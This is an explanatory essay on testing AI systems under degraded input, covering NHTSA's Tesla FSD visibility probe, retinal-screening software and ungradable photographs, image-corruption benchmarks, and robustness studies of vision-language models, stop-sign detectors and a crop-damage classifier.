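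Tesla's answers on distances and timings were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer eight other requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon-counting and the individual crashes. No answers had become public by early December, and there was no sign of a recall over FSD's visibility warnings. NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which would mean September 2027. NHTSA had earlier conducted an engineering analysis of Autopilot, Tesla's more basic driver assistance, and Tesla filed a recall in December 2023 after discussions with the agency, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

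The public may never see the figures. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use them to improve their technology and that "nefarious actors" could use them to smear its brand. One later response has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Secrecy is easier to defend for Tesla's algorithms than for the distance at which its cars can detect a stopped vehicle in fog. Buyers in other fields can avoid this problem by specifying in the contract which test results the seller must disclose.

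### How early the warning must come

Suppose an obstacle is standing still in the road. After the warning, the driver needs a time t to take over, during which the car keeps its speed v. The driver then brakes with deceleration a. The car travels

d = vt + v²/(2a)

before it stops. At 29 m/s (104 km/h), with 2.5 seconds to take over and braking at 7 m/s², this is 72.5 + 60.1, or about 133 m. The warning must therefore come about 4.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. More than half the distance goes by before the driver touches the brake, so a late warning is very costly.

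| Distance from warning to obstacle | Impact speed for a car travelling at 104 km/h | Highest speed from which the driver could stop |
|---|---|---|
| 133 m | None | 104 km/h |
| 120 m | 48 km/h | 97 km/h |
| 100 m | 77 km/h | 86 km/h |
| 75 m | 102 km/h | 70 km/h |
| 50 m | 104 km/h | 51 km/h |

Suppose fog prevents the camera from detecting a stopped car until it is 100 m away. If the system waits to detect an obstacle before it warns the driver, the car hits the obstacle at 77 km/h or more. The system therefore has to issue the warning in response to the fog itself, before an obstacle appears. At 104 km/h, it has to do this whenever the camera's detection distance drops below 133 m, even though the road may still look quite clear to the driver at that range.

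The system's own delay adds to this distance. If it needs 1.5 seconds to recognise an obscurity and issue the alert, the car covers another 44 m, so the obscurity has to come into view at least 176 m before the obstacle. Dense patches are especially difficult. If a lorry has stopped 50 m inside a dust cloud and the system reacts only once the dust surrounds the car, the driver has 1.7 seconds and hits the lorry at full speed. To give the full 133 m of warning, the system must recognise the cloud at least 83 m before the car enters it. NHTSA is therefore right to start timing when the obscurity first comes into view.

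The required distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the vehicle ahead is moving steadily at 15 m/s instead of standing still, 49 m is enough. On a wet road, where the car might brake at only 4 m/s², the distance rises to 178 m. A driver who takes 5 seconds to respond because they were looking at a phone needs 205 m on a dry road. The seller's marketing can affect this response time. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, questioned Tesla about public statements that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention". A tester should therefore measure takeover times with ordinary drivers who have used the system for a while, since alert test drivers will be faster.

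The calculation also assumes that the driver brakes hard, which people rarely do for an obstacle they cannot see. In glare, a driver with a sun visor may see more than the camera, so handing over helps. In thick fog, the driver may see no better than the camera, so handing over does not solve the problem, and the car should slow down as well as warn the driver. With 50 m of visibility, the driver can stop in time only from 51 km/h or less, so a criterion for fog should include a maximum speed.

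### Missed degradation and needless handovers

A degradation detector can make two kinds of error. In a *missed degradation*, the system keeps operating on input that is too poor to rely on, without warning the driver in time. In a *needless handover*, it warns the driver or gives up control although the input was good enough. Eye-screening software can make the same two errors, since it has to reject photographs that are too poor to grade without rejecting good ones.

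Most detectors score how bad the picture is and warn when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more fog but also produces more needless handovers. Suppose poor visibility makes a handover necessary in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. Over a million minutes, three settings of an imaginary detector might perform as follows.

| Setting | Missed, out of 1,000 degraded minutes | Needless, out of 999,000 clear minutes | Share of all warnings that are needless |
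|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 10 (1%) | 9,990 (1%) | 91% |
| Medium | 50 (5%) | 999 (0.1%) | 51% |
| Insensitive | 300 (30%) | 100 (0.01%) | 12% |

The sensitive setting misjudges 1% of clear minutes and 1% of dangerous ones. Because clear minutes are far more common, ten warnings out of eleven are needless, and the driver gets a needless one every 100 minutes. Many drivers would soon ignore the warnings or stop using the system. The insensitive setting gives a needless warning about once in 167 hours, which few people would mind, but it misses nearly a third of the dangerous minutes.

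As with selective risk and coverage for the pharmacy's form reader, a limit on only one error is easy to meet. The system could avoid missed warnings by handing over constantly, or avoid false warnings by never warning the driver. The criterion therefore has to set a maximum for both errors, and the seller has to meet both limits with the same threshold and the same software version.

NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct and incorrect detections by two versions of Tesla's degradation detector, the threshold, and the number of fog, glare and dust examples in the training and test data. It also asks how Tesla has reduced false detections and needless braking since April 2023, and whether the changes caused more missed degradations. Needless handovers could drop because the detector improved or because its threshold was raised, and telling which requires the counts of both correct and incorrect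 detections.

A seller can also make needless warnings less annoying without changing the detector. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and what the company knew about the effect on drivers. There may be a good reason, since people learn to ignore a loud alarm that is usually wrong. But a driver who is looking away can miss a silent yellow message, and the warning would still count as a success in the detector's statistics. Testers should therefore count a degradation as detected only if the driver responds in time to stop.

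A criterion could require a car travelling at 104 km/h on a dry road to give a warning at least 133 m before a hidden, stationary obstacle, tested separately in glare, fog, smoke and dust at stated severities. It could allow at most one needless handover in, say, 50 hours of driving in good visibility. Those hours should include low sun, light haze and wet roads, because a detector rarely raises a false alarm under a clear midday sky.

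## Eye screening and photographs that cannot be graded

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule.

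To screen for the disease, a nurse or technician photographs each retina through the pupil, and a specialist checks the photographs for blocked or leaking vessels, small bleeds and fatty deposits. The specialist often works elsewhere and may take weeks to reply. Software can grade the photographs while the patient waits.

A photograph is *ungradable* if it shows too little of the retina to support a judgement. A cataract may cloud the view, a small pupil may let in too little light, or the operator may not focus the camera properly. Screening software therefore often has a *quality gate*, a check that rejects poor photographs instead of grading them. Like Tesla's visibility warning, the gate is a form of degradation detection, but a clinic has more time to respond than a driver does. It can take another photograph, widen the pupil with eye drops or send the patient to a doctor.

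### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR grades photographs without a doctor. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that brought it to market. Between January and July 2017, the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten US primary care practices. The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, so an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final.

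The camera operators were practice staff who had never photographed an eye before the study, and they received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye and had up to three attempts to produce a set the software would accept. If all three failed, they widened the patient's pupils with drops, which could take half an hour, and could try three more times. The patient counted as ungradable only if those attempts also failed.

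Professional photographers then photographed the same patients with a different camera, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and took scans to measure the retina's thickness. Three expert readers graded these images without knowing the software's result. Because they had separate, better photographs, they could tell whether a patient the software had rejected was ill.

The software had to detect *referable disease*, which here means retinopathy beyond the mild stage or swelling at the centre of the retina. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears.

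| | Level the trial had to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The results are estimates from a statistical model. In the raw counts, the system correctly classified 173 of 198 patients with the disease (87.4%) and 556 of 621 without it (89.5%). The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the target. The trial ruled out a sensitivity of 75%, as its plan required, but the true sensitivity could still be a little below 85%.

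### Imageability and the patients left out

Abràmoff and colleagues define *imageability*, a per-patient measure of coverage, as the share of expert-graded patients for whom the software gave a result. This was 819 of 852 patients, or 96.1%.

The sensitivity and specificity exclude the other 33 patients. Ten of them (30%) had referable disease, compared with 24% of the patients the software graded. If those ten count as missed, sensitivity falls from 87.4% to 83.2% (173 of 208), which is below the target but well above the 75% that the trial had to rule out. If the clinics instead refer all 33 to a doctor, sensitivity rises to 88.0%, but specificity falls from 89.5% to 86.3%, because 23 of them had no referable disease. The way these patients are counted changes the results only a little because the software rejected so few.

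Abràmoff and colleagues did calculate a worst case for a different group, the 40 patients whose expert grading was missing. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%.

The 73 patients missing from the main analysis were not a random sample. Nearly half had a cloudy lens or one that the experts could not assess, compared with 10% of the others. Black patients made up 47% of the 73 and 28% of the rest. The trial found no significant difference by race, although comparing those two shares directly gives a p-value of about 0.001. The 73 include patients with missing expert grades as well as those the software rejected, so the gap does not show that the software's rejections were at fault.

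Rejections can also cluster in particular patients, for whom retaking the photographs may not help. In a separate test of consistency, operators took ten sets of photographs of each of 24 people, and all five sets that the software rejected came from one person.

### What the US regulator required

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, lists three risks to health: false positives, false negatives, and an operator's failure to provide photographs of sufficient quality.

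To control that third risk, the maker must train operators and test whether the training works. It must also measure performance under the expected conditions of use, and how much results vary with the operator and the camera. IDx aimed for newly trained operators to obtain four usable photographs from at least 80% of the patients who completed the procedure. This minimum coverage is lenient, since a system that rejected one patient in five would have met it. The rules for this class of device contain no numerical limits on rejections or sensitivity. They also cover later products from makers including AEYE Health and Eyenuk, according to the FDA's *Total Product Life Cycle* database.

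After a rejection, the label requires the clinic to retest the patient immediately or refer them to an eye doctor, so a missing result never counts as an all-clear. If the software still gives no result after the drops, the label warns that the patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or a cataract. The label also restricts IDx-DR to a single camera model, which limits the range of conditions it has to handle.

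### Google's system in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses in its clinics were already photographing patients' eyes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when Google gave the nurses software to grade the photographs. The researchers visited eleven clinics over eight months, observing and interviewing the nurses.

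Beede and colleagues found that, under the old system, nurses emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist usually replied one to two weeks later. Some confirmations took up to ten weeks. Google's software had identified the disease with more than 90% accuracy in the laboratory and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

In the clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Its designers had trained the model on high-quality images and set the system to reject any below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They had no time for six attempts or a half-hour wait for eye drops to work, both of which the trial had allowed.

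Suppose a fifth of photographs cannot be graded, and each patient has one photograph taken of each eye. This would affect 20% of patients if both photographs always failed together, and 36% if they failed independently. A limit on rejections therefore has to state whether it counts photographs or patients. The count can also depend on the software. When testers in Oslo used EyeArt, a competitor of IDx-DR, it reported both eyes as ungradable if either one was. They worked around this by uploading the good eye's photographs twice, according to *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025).

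Poor internet connections also disrupted screening. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload and that some clinics lost their connection altogether. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours. A test that sends stored photographs to the software over a fast connection would not measure this delay or count an outage as a failure to give a result.

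Patients whose photographs the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs. They were especially frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected photograph and believed the patient's trip was unnecessary.

The researchers then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each ungradable photograph together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). The software was no more accurate, but a rejected photograph no longer automatically meant a trip for the patient. The change also gave more work to eye specialists, who are scarce in Thailand.

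*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) gives a better picture of accuracy. It reports a larger Thai study of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, from December 2018 to March 2020. The software detected 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, while the specialists who checked the same photographs detected 84.8%. Specificity was about 95% for both. The study excluded patients if neither eye could be photographed, and referred 31.5% of the rest for disease, poor eyesight or ungradable photographs. The software can therefore read photographs as well as a specialist and still refer many patients to one. Google Research reports that its partners in India, Thailand and Australia have since used the model for more than a million screenings.

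### Rejection rates since then

The share of images rejected as ungradable still varies widely, from 3% to 24% in systems already in use, according to *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review of published studies.

Some of the variation comes from the procedure around the software. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) tested the software from the US trial on 875 inpatients at a German diabetes hospital. To imitate a busy practice, the examiners used no drops and did not retake rejected photographs. The software graded 63.4% of the patients and rejected the photographs of 26.1%. The examiners could not obtain a full set from the other 10.5%.

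In the US trial, 64.7% of patients needed only one set of photographs, almost the same share as in Germany. The patient groups differed, so the match may be partly chance, but it suggests that repeat attempts and drops account for much of the trial's 96% imageability. An imageability figure means little unless the seller also states how many attempts the operator had and whether they used drops.

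The rejection rate also depends on how much practice the operator has had. The software rejected 46.9% of a medical student's cases on the first day and none on the fourth. After a break of 196 days, the rate had risen to 18.8%. A seller who runs the acceptance test with experienced operators will get a lower rejection rate than a clinic where staff change often.

Whether the software returns a result also varies with the patient. Hunfeld and colleagues obtained a result for only 32% of patients whose pupils were narrower than 3 mm. The patients whom the software graded were 46 years old on average, compared with 61 for those it rejected. The examiners also failed to obtain a full set of photographs from 37% of patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, compared with 10.5% of all patients. The study looked at one factor at a time, so age or cataract may explain part of this. Even so,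 leaving out patients without a result removes some of the sickest people from the accuracy figures.

The software detected 94.4% of severe disease among the patients it graded, with a specificity of 90.5%. Both figures fell when Hunfeld and colleagues included the patients without a result. Across all grades of disease, the software's grade exactly matched the one from an eye doctor's examination for 54.2% of the patients it graded, but for only 34.2% of everyone examined. It rated the disease too severe in 41.0% of graded patients and too mild in 4.8%.

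*Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) reports a far better result. EyeArt could grade 1,992 of 1,996 photographs (99.8%), taken with the main camera model of the German study and again without drops. The operators worked in the same lighting throughout, and people in a screening programme are usually healthier than hospital inpatients. To choose between the two figures, a buyer needs to know which setting is more like their own.

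The judgement that a photograph is ungradable is uncertain. Human readers in *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) rejected from 3% to 27% of images. In one study in the 2025 review, the software rejected 36% and the ophthalmologist 16%. Software and ophthalmologists were much closer in the German study, where only 5.1% of all available photographs were rejected by the software but gradable by an ophthalmologist. Most rejections there were due to poor photographs, so more lenient software would have helped few patients. Asking specialists to grade a sample of rejected photographs is a cheap way for a clinic to tell whether its photographs are poor or its software is too strict.

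### One system, three scores

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have referable disease. The software rejects the photographs of 200 patients as ungradable, and 60 of these patients have the disease. Of the 800 patients it grades, 140 have the disease, and it flags 126 of them. Of the 660 without the disease, it correctly clears 594 and wrongly flags 66.

| How the 200 rejected patients count | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients sent to a doctor |
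|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded | 126 of 140 (90%) | 594 of 660 (90%) | 192 |
| Sent home, so any disease is missed | 126 of 200 (63%) | 734 of 800 (92%) | 192 |
| Referred to a doctor | 186 of 200 (93%) | 594 of 800 (74%) | 392 |

Every row uses the same software and photographs. The software looks good under the first method. It looks dangerous under the second, because more than a third of the people with the disease go home without treatment. It looks safe but expensive under the third, because it sends twice as many people to a doctor.

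The right row depends on what the clinic does with patients whose photographs cannot be graded. Excluding them measures only how well the software reads a good photograph. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026), a study in Liberia, leaves ungradable images out of its accuracy analysis. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* (2022) includes them, because cataracts are common there and a patient with a dense one needs a referral anyway.

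As with the pharmacy's form reader, the criterion therefore needs both a minimum accuracy and a limit on rejections, and the seller should meet both using the same rule for rejecting photographs. The criterion should count patients rather than photographs, including patients for whom no photograph was obtained, and specify how many attempts are allowed and whether pupil-dilating drops are used.

### Whom a strict gate protects

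The case for a strict gate is that a false all-clear is the worst result a screening system can give. The patient goes home reassured and may not return for a year or more, and with a system like IDx-DR no doctor looks at the photograph. A patient whose photograph the software rejects at least knows they still need an examination.

This argument assumes that rejected patients get one. Suppose the clinic in the example makes its gate stricter and rejects 400 patients instead of 200.

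| | Ordinary gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the software flags | 126 | 86 |
| Patients with the disease whom it wrongly clears | 14 | 4 |
| Patients with the disease whom it rejects | 60 | 110 |
| Sensitivity, with rejected patients excluded | 90% | 96% |
| Disease found if every rejected patient sees a doctor | 186 | 196 |
| Disease found if half of them do | 156 | 141 |
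| Disease found if none do | 126 | 86 |

The strict gate rejects photographs from 50 more people with the disease. The software would have flagged 40 of these people and wrongly cleared 10, so rejecting their photographs finds more disease only if more than 80% of the 50 go on to see a doctor. In general, rejecting a doubtful photograph makes sense when the patient is more likely to see a doctor than the software is to detect the disease in that photograph.

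The calculation assumes that every patient the software flags sees a doctor. If flagged patients miss their appointments as often as those whose photographs are rejected, the strict gate always finds more disease but requires more appointments. But a patient told that the software found signs of disease probably has a stronger reason to travel than one told that the photograph could not be graded.

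A strict image-quality check protects patients at a city hospital with its own eye department, because most of those whose photographs are rejected will see a doctor. The same check can harm patients at a rural clinic, where an old camera and a bright room lead to more rejections and patients have further to travel.

*Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* (2022) reports that camera resolution in Thailand's national programme ranges from 2 to 18 megapixels. With handheld cameras and without pupil-dilating drops, human graders found only about 75% of images gradable, according to *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images* (2021). If nine clinics reject 4% of their patients and a tenth of equal size rejects 40%, the average is only 7.6%, so a limit on the average could miss the tenth clinic. The maximum rejection rate should therefore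 apply to each clinic separately, like a per-condition floor.

A more lenient gate may not be right for the tenth clinic. If the model learned only from sharp photographs, its accuracy on blurred ones may be poor, and the seller would have to test it on them before loosening the gate. Darkening the room or training the operator is safer where that solves the problem, but neither will clear a lens clouded by a cataract. *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2026) describes screening in a São Paulo shelter, where nurses and students took the photographs with a portable camera. Whenever the retina was ungradable, a specialist checked pictures of the front of the eye for a clouded lens. The 2019 study of human readers cites an estimate that about half of patients with ungradable photographs have significant eye disease, so referring them is often useful.

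A contract can also specify who pays when a clinic exceeds the maximum rejection rate. If the seller has promised that the software works with the clinic's existing cameras, the seller should pay for better cameras or for a specialist to review the rejected photographs. Without a clause assigning these costs, patients pay through bus fares and lost wages.

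## Image corruption benchmarks and how to build a representative test set

A clinic that wants to test screening software on blurred photographs can collect blurred ones or blur sharp ones. Researchers in image recognition have often chosen to damage good photographs, because they already know what the photographs show and can make as many damaged copies as they like. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the usual template for such test sets.

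### ImageNet-C and its score

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs of objects and animals that software must sort into categories. Hendrycks and Dietterich damaged its validation photographs in 15 ways, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Most imitate a real cause; Gaussian noise, for example, resembles the grain of a photograph taken in poor light. A program applies each kind at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the validation set. The severities are levels set in the program, not physical measurements, so "fog, severity 3" does not correspond to a visibility range in metres.

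To score a model, the tester adds up its error rates E at the five severities of a corruption c and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that serves as the baseline:

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + E(2,c) + E(3,c) + E(4,c) + E(5,c)] / [the same sum for AlexNet]

The division adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption. Fog, for example, hides an object more than a change in brightness does. The average of the 15 results is the *mean corruption error*, or mCE. The invented example below uses only two corruptions and gives error rates in per cent.

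| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, AlexNet | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 300 | 100% |
| Fog, new model | 25 | 28 | 32 | 40 | 55 | 180 | 60% |
| Blur, AlexNet | 62 | 72 | 82 | 90 | 94 | 400 | 100% |
| Blur, new model | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 85 | 320 | 80% |

The new model's mean corruption error is 70%.

### What the average conceals

A model with error rates of 10, 15, 25, 50 and 80% in fog would also get a corruption error of 60%, even though it is much better than the new model in light fog and much worse in thick fog. The ratio to AlexNet also does not show how often a model is wrong. With a corruption error of 80% for blur, the new model makes 80% as many errors as AlexNet, but it still gets 64% of blurred photographs wrong.

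The average also hides differences between kinds of damage. ResNet-50, a widely used network, has a mean corruption error of 76.7%, but its error is 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur. A buyer who relies on the average can even choose the wrong model. A version of VGG-19 has a lower mean error than the smaller ResNet-18, at 81.6% against 84.7%. On pixelated pictures, ResNet-18 has the lower error, at 80% against 85%, so a buyer with low-resolution cameras should prefer it.

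A model can also score better on damaged photographs without being less affected by the damage. ResNet-50 gets 23.9% of undamaged photographs wrong, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each model's error on undamaged photographs to measure only the decline, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks did better on damaged photographs mainly because they were more accurate overall.

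Finally, the benchmark's mean gives all 15 types of corruption equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as poor light. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, define corruption robustness as an average over real-world corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. Equal weights are reasonable for a general benchmark, which has no particular user, but a buyer has an operational profile and should use it to set the weights.

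### From artificial damage to new photographs

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a good ImageNet-C score means that a model is robust in general, as a seller might claim. The study evaluated 204 models in 213 test conditions. Some conditions used artificial changes, including 38 corruptions. Others used unmodified photographs that differed from ImageNet's in some natural way, such as newly collected images of the same categories, objects in unusual scenes, and video frames.

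They first had to separate robustness from accuracy, because a model that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on new ones too. They fitted a curve β to the standard models, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the ordinary ones. A model's *effective robustness* is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

ρ = (accuracy on new photographs) − β(accuracy on ordinary photographs)

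Suppose that standard models with 80% accuracy on ordinary photographs typically score 68% on new ones, and that those with 85% score 74%. A seller changes its training method, and its model's accuracy rises from 80% to 85% on ordinary photographs and from 68% to 75% on new ones. The seller can truthfully advertise a gain of seven points on new photographs, but standard models typically gain six points there when they improve from 80% to 85% on ordinary ones, so the model's effective robustness is one point.

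By this measure, robustness to artificial changes carried over little or not at all to natural ones, and most techniques for making models robust had no effect on the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied collections of photographs was the main exception, but the gains were small. The best models in the high-accuracy range gained one to two points on the new photographs, and one model trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

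Some techniques produced effective robustness but made models less accurate on the new images. In one video test, models trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to a picture beat the accuracy predicted from their standard test scores by 6.7 points on average. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on the same video frames than a ResNet-50 without that training. A buyer should therefore also check that a technique raises accuracy on the new photographs.

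Taori and colleagues showed that a model that copes with artificial fog may do no better than others on photographs of an unfamiliar street. They did not show that artificial fog is a bad substitute for real fog. The natural shifts mostly concerned what a photograph shows and how someone took it, and few of the photographs were degraded by anything like fog or a dirty lens. A seller who offers an ImageNet-C score as evidence about a buyer's own photographs still has to test the model on those photographs.

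### Vision-language models: blur against missing parts

The models in those studies only sort pictures into categories. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are far more capable, and mild damage often reduces their accuracy only slightly. In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven of them on multiple-choice questions about diagrams in mathematics and chemistry. They applied blur, low contrast, rotation and a crop towards the centre, each at four severities. In a separate test, they cut away increasing amounts of the picture from each of the four sides separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

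| Model | Mathematics: clean | Corrupted | Cut from one side | Chemistry: clean | Corrupted | Cut from one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 71.9 | 69.4 | 34.4 | 85.1 | 84.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.6 | 68.6 | 63.5 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.2 | 58.2 | 59.7 | 85.1 | 80.3 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 32.0 | 34.5 | 11.4 | 58.0 | 53.5 | 18.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 32.4 | 32.4 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 46.9 |

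In chemistry, InternVL and GPT-4.1 perform equally well on clean pictures. InternVL is slightly ahead on corrupted pictures but 27 points behind when part of the picture is missing. A buyer who tested only with blur and low contrast would probably choose InternVL, which would be the worse choice if users often sent partial screenshots.

Cutting away part of a picture makes the input incomplete, so the right response may be to abstain, but the test counts only the correct letter as a success. In one of the study's examples, the cut removed parts of the molecules being compared, and the model's reasoning didn't mention that anything was missing. In about 3,400 of the failures that Rehman and Shafique classified, the cut had removed or hidden the answer labels. Some of InternVL's drop in score therefore comes from forced guesses. Forced guesses can't explain the whole drop, since Qwen faced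 the same cuts in mathematics and lost only six points.

Qwen may have recovered the answer from what remained of the picture or worked it out from the wording of the question. A tester can check by asking the same questions with a blank picture. This check seems necessary because LLaVA scored the same on clean and corrupted pictures in both subjects, as would a model that mostly ignored the pictures. If the acceptance criterion limited only the drop in score, such a model would pass as perfectly robust.

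The third set of questions, also in chemistry, shows how a weak test can mislead. No model got more than 22% right on clean pictures, so scores had little room to fall. Judging by the scores, the set has only about 46 questions, so one question moves a score by about two points. Several models did better on corrupted pictures than on clean ones. Claude Opus 4.7 got none right on clean pictures and 13.6% on cut ones, a result Rehman and Shafique do not attribute to any single cause. Testers should check that models can do the task on clean pictures before corrupting them.

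Some of the models, including GPT-4.1, are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so these scores are a poor guide to what a buyer could get today. The gap in scores between blurred images and images with missing parts is still worth testing for in any new model.

### A stop sign in bad weather, partly hidden

ImageNet-C applies one kind of corruption at a time, but a road can be dark, wet and foggy at once, with a lorry in front of a sign. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests such combinations in a driving simulator at NIST. A car approaches a stop sign at 48 km/h while five object detectors process the camera image. The car passes if the detectors' average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is 25.55 m from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road, and does not fall below 0.75 after that.

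The first round combined three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and the sun's direction with four levels of obstruction, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second round added 1,056 scenarios with more extreme weather and further obstacles, including bushes and signs with altered colour and texture. The detectors passed easily with a clear view in good weather. The table shows some of the scenes in which they failed.

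| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settled above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | Under 14 m |
| Rain at night, same ambulance | About 0 | 12 to 13 m |
| Rain by day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog at night, same ambulance | About 0 | 11 to 12 m |
| Clear weather, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
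| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

At 48 km/h a car covers about 13 m in one second. If it recognises a sign from 12 m away and needs a second to react, it passes the sign before it starts to brake.

In these scenes, the ambulance alone delayed recognition to less than 14 m, and bad weather reduced that distance by only another metre or two. Fog and low light were the most harmful kinds of weather overall, but a test that varied only the weather would have missed the ambulance's larger effect. The study shows that such failures can happen but not how often, because the scenes are selected examples and Vassilev and colleagues do not report what share of the 2,028 scenarios failed.

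The pass threshold is also too lenient in the rain. By the study's own formula, the car needs about 51 m to stop on a wet road, but all scenarios use the dry-road stopping distance. Rain makes the sign harder to see, and the car must also detect it earlier, so the threshold has to be stricter for a wet road than for a dry one.

Two drives with a real car, in which a person stood partly in front of the sign, produced similar failures. At 16 km/h the detectors recognised the sign from 28 m, lost it at about 10 m and detected it again at 7 m. Their confidence fell from 0.85 to 0.15 when they lost it. A test at a single distance could have missed this failure. Hendrycks and Dietterich's companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, is designed to measure such instability by counting how often a model's answer changes between slightly different versions of a picture.

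At 40 km/h, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance. Because they agreed, a system that relied on disagreement between detectors to flag bad inputs would have given no warning.

The real drives support the simulated results for obstruction, but neither drive tested the detectors in fog or rain. The simulator's weather is simplified, and its camera produces clear images even at speeds where a real camera's images would blur. The detectors were also trained on a general collection of photographs rather than on driving images, so their scores don't show how well any car on sale would perform.

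### Damage that never reached the model

A test can also apply realistic image corruption in the wrong place. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) presents a system for insurers in Kenya, where farmers photograph their maize with ordinary phones to support a claim. One model classifies the crop as healthy or damaged. If it flags possible damage, another model classifies the cause as drought or weeds.

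To test robustness, they added either blur and colour changes or random noise to the first model's input photographs. The score for recognising drought did not change because the second model, which recognises drought, always received the undamaged photograph. They then damaged the second model's input as well. The table compares the system's F1 scores with those of a simpler single model. F1 combines the share of drought cases found with the share of drought diagnoses that are correct.

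| Damage to the photograph | Second model, given the clean photograph | Second model, given the damaged one | Single model, given the damaged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.877 |
| Blur and colour changes | 0.893 | 0.868 | 0.734 |
| Noise | 0.893 | 0.570 | 0.802 |

The second model does far worse than the single model when its own input is noisy, but it does better with blur and colour changes, perhaps because its training included more of them.

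Hagbe and colleagues themselves attribute the stability to the design of the system, not to anything the model learned. They defend the first test by arguing that the second model would run on a server with controlled image processing. That argument covers damage that arises on the way to the first model, but not noise from a cheap phone in poor light, which is already in the original photograph and so reaches both models.

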